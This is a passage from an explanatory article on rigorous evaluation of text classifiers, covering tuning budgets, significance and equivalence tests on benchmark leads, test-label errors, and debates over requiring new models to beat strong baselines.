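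Giving each model the same number of tuning trials is a reasonable default. An alternative is to give each model the same computing time, but then a linear classifier may get hundreds of trials for every one a transformer gets. That comparison is fair for choosing a tool on a fixed budget, but not for judging which design is better.

Researchers should choose settings on validation data, never on the test set, because the highest of many noisy scores is probably a lucky one. This problem is known as the winner's curse. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it arises when people tune prompts on the same benchmark items they later report results on. It proposes a protocol that freezes the shortlist of candidates after the search and uses repeated splits of the data.

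Networks also need several training runs from different random starts, with the mean and spread reported. Zhang and Wallace found that chance can move a score by more than a point. A linear SVM gives nearly the same result every time, so comparing it with a network's best run favors the network.

Two kinds of bag-of-words baseline are worth running because they test different things:

- **A linear classifier on TF-IDF weights**, which learns only from the labeled texts. It takes little extra effort to try both an SVM and logistic regression, with and without bigrams, and the better choice varies between datasets.
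- **Averaged embeddings**, with the same word vectors and final classifier as the new network. The network's lead over this model is a fair estimate of what its middle layers add.

If the network beats both baselines, training it again on texts with their words shuffled can help to show why. Any lead over averaged embeddings that remains probably doesn't come from word order.

It also helps to report the hardware and separate times for the final training run, the whole search and classifying 1,000 new texts. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether a model is slow or its designers just searched longer.

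Finally, the researcher should test both models on texts from another source that have the same labels. Someone who trained on Yelp reviews could test on Amazon reviews, for instance, since both have positive and negative classes. Texts from a single source can share accidental clues to the label, such as the signatures in 20 Newsgroups.

### Is a lead of 60 texts in 60,000 real?

Concatenated pooling's lead over the 29-layer CNN on Yahoo topics, 0.10 points, came to 60 of the 60,000 test texts.

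Whether 60 is a lot depends on how often the models differ. Let b be the number of texts that only the first model gets right, c the number that only the second gets right, and n the size of the test set. Texts that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. The difference in accuracy d and its standard error are

d = (b − c) / n

SE ≈ √(b + c) / n

The 95% confidence interval is d plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Suppose exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of the Yahoo texts, or 6,000. Then b is 3,030 and c is 2,970. The standard error is √6,000 / 60,000, or 0.13 points, and the margin is 0.25 points. The true difference could plausibly be from 0.15 points in the CNN's favor to 0.35 points in pooling's favor.

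The 10% is an assumption, because Shen and colleagues copied the CNN's score, which doesn't show which texts the CNN got right. But the conclusion hardly depends on it. A lead of 60 texts would be significant only if b + c were below about 940, or 1.6% of the test set, and a bag of word vectors and a 29-layer character network are unlikely to make such similar errors.

The same calculation for AG News, with a disagreement of 5%, looks like this:

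| | Yahoo | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Test texts | 60,000 | 7,600 |
| Rival of concatenated pooling | 29-layer CNN | fastText with bigrams |
| Lead of concatenated pooling | 0.10 points (60 texts) | 0.16 points (about 12 texts) |
| Texts that only one model gets right (assumed) | 6,000 | 380 |
| 95% interval for the difference | −0.15 to 0.35 | −0.34 to 0.66 |
| 90% interval for the difference | −0.11 to 0.31 | −0.26 to 0.58 |

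These intervals are still too narrow because they account only for the random choice of test texts. They leave out the variation between training runs and the advantage of choosing the best of several pooling variants after seeing the test scores.

### When "no significant difference" means a tie

Neither lead is significant, but that doesn't prove the models are equally good, because a small test set can miss a real improvement. Suppose a new model's true accuracy is two points higher, the test set has 500 texts, and one model is right and the other wrong on 10% of them. The expected lead is 10 texts, with a standard error of √50, or about 7 texts. To be significant, the lead has to be at least about two standard errors, or 14 texts, which happens only about 29% of the time.

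An equivalence test assumes that two classifiers differ by a meaningful amount unless the data show otherwise. Before looking at the scores, the researcher chooses the largest difference that would not matter in practice, say half a percentage point of accuracy, or five mistakes in 1,000 texts. The test then checks whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. At the usual 5% level, they do if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −0.5 and 0.5 points.

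On Yahoo, the interval stays within half a point, so under the assumed disagreement the two models are equivalent to within that limit. On AG News, the interval extends to 0.58, and the 7,600 texts are too few to show either a difference or equivalence. With a limit of a quarter of a point, the Yahoo results wouldn't show equivalence either.

The limit has to come from the application. If it came from the results, a researcher who wanted to report a tie could widen it until the interval fit.

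### Wrong labels

Errors in the test labels also limit what a score can show. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) examined ten test sets, using a program to flag suspicious labels and crowd workers to check them. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The estimated error rates for the three text datasets were 1.1% on 20 Newsgroups, 2.9% on IMDB and 3.9% on Amazon reviews. The audit did not include AG News, Yahoo or Yelp.

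If the errors are random, a classifier that is always right would score about 97% on IMDB and 99% on 20 Newsgroups. The best score on 20 Newsgroups in the review by Galke and colleagues was 92.7%, so label errors explain only a small part of the mistakes there. Random errors also shrink a lead only a little. With two classes and a share e of the labels flipped, a true difference D appears as

(1 − 2e) · D

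so on IMDB a true lead of two points would look like 1.9.

The estimates are rough because the workers often disagreed. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) had new workers recheck the flagged IMDB and Amazon reviews under a stricter procedure. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement), rose from 0.014 to 0.556 for Amazon and from 0.131 to 0.464 for IMDB. The new workers accepted the labels of only 162 of the 268 flagged Amazon reviews whose labels the first workers had accepted. The error rate is probably lower on the two-class Amazon set that Sada and colleagues used, since two prompted language models classified about 98% of it correctly without any labeled examples.

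Systematic labeling errors are more troublesome than random ones. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reviewed a well-known collection of scanned business documents and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. In the "letter" category, 31% were wrong, and most of the letters that needed a new label were really memos. If the training and test labels contain the same mistake, a classifier can learn to call certain memos letters and be marked correct for it. Its score can then exceed the supposed ceiling. A more flexible model may learn these mistakes better, which would exaggerate its lead over a simple baseline. The 2021 audit found something similar with images. Some smaller networks beat larger ones on the images whose labels it corrected, although the larger ones had led on the original labels.

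When two models are close, the easiest check is to have someone relabel a few hundred texts that only one of them got right, without seeing the original labels or the predictions. Only texts like these affect the difference in accuracy. If many of their original labels are wrong, the lead may not be real.

### Objections to baseline comparisons

A tie on an easy benchmark is weak evidence about harder tasks. On GLUE, for example, averaged word vectors did no better than guessing on grammar, where BERT did well. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues more generally that many factors besides a method's merit, including the choice of benchmarks, decide which method looks best. A tie also means that the new model's designers can't use that benchmark to show that their model handles word order better. They could add a task where shuffling the words lowers the score, such as PAWS.

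Baselines can also show that a benchmark is easier than it sounds. *Troubling Trends* cites a study of a reading comprehension test based on news articles, in which 73% of the questions could be answered from one sentence and 2% required several. Linear classifiers and simpler networks outperformed the complicated networks designed for the test.

Critics may also over-tune the baseline, since they have as strong a motive to make it win as the designers of a new model have to make it lose. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues gave each simple method 35 trials but ran the neural recommenders with their published settings. They also compared each neural method with several baselines, which gives the simple side more chances to win. The choice of baseline hardly matters for CMN, the neural model that lost to popular items, because all four tuned baselines beat it on the main measure on a dataset of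 scientific articles. When critics do pick the best of several baselines, they should choose it on validation data. Heavy tuning doesn't always help a baseline. When Lin tuned BM25's and RM3's settings together for the second paper's test, the score fell from 0.299 to 0.296, apparently from overfitting.

The most serious objection to requiring new models to beat strong baselines is that it may slow work on ideas that succeed only later. For example, SkipThought was pre-trained on unlabeled books but did slightly worse on practical tasks than Wieting and Kiela's best random encoder. A strict reviewer could have rejected pre-training on that evidence, although BERT later succeeded by learning from unlabeled text in a different way.

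Lin had accepted part of this argument in 2018, writing that neural methods might open up new directions even if they did not yet beat older ones, and that papers that admitted this and offered insight instead would be welcome. Lin's complaint was about papers that claimed to beat the older methods. Soon afterwards, *Simple Applications of BERT for Ad Hoc Document Retrieval* (Yang, Zhang and Lin, 2019) reported the highest average precision of any neural approach on its news and microblog collections. Lin then withdrew the criticism in *The neural hype, justified!* (2021), written only a year after the first essay. By 2020, Lin, Nogueira and Yates were writing a long survey of the new methods, *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*.

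This history suggests that strong baselines don't hide real advances for long. BERT's gains were large enough to show against strong baselines on both retrieval and GLUE. Weak baselines may slow good ideas more, because when nearly every paper reports an improvement, a real one is harder to notice. The risk with strong baselines comes mainly from requiring a method to beat them before it can be published. A journal or conference can require authors to report a well-tuned baseline and still accept a paper whose method loses to it.
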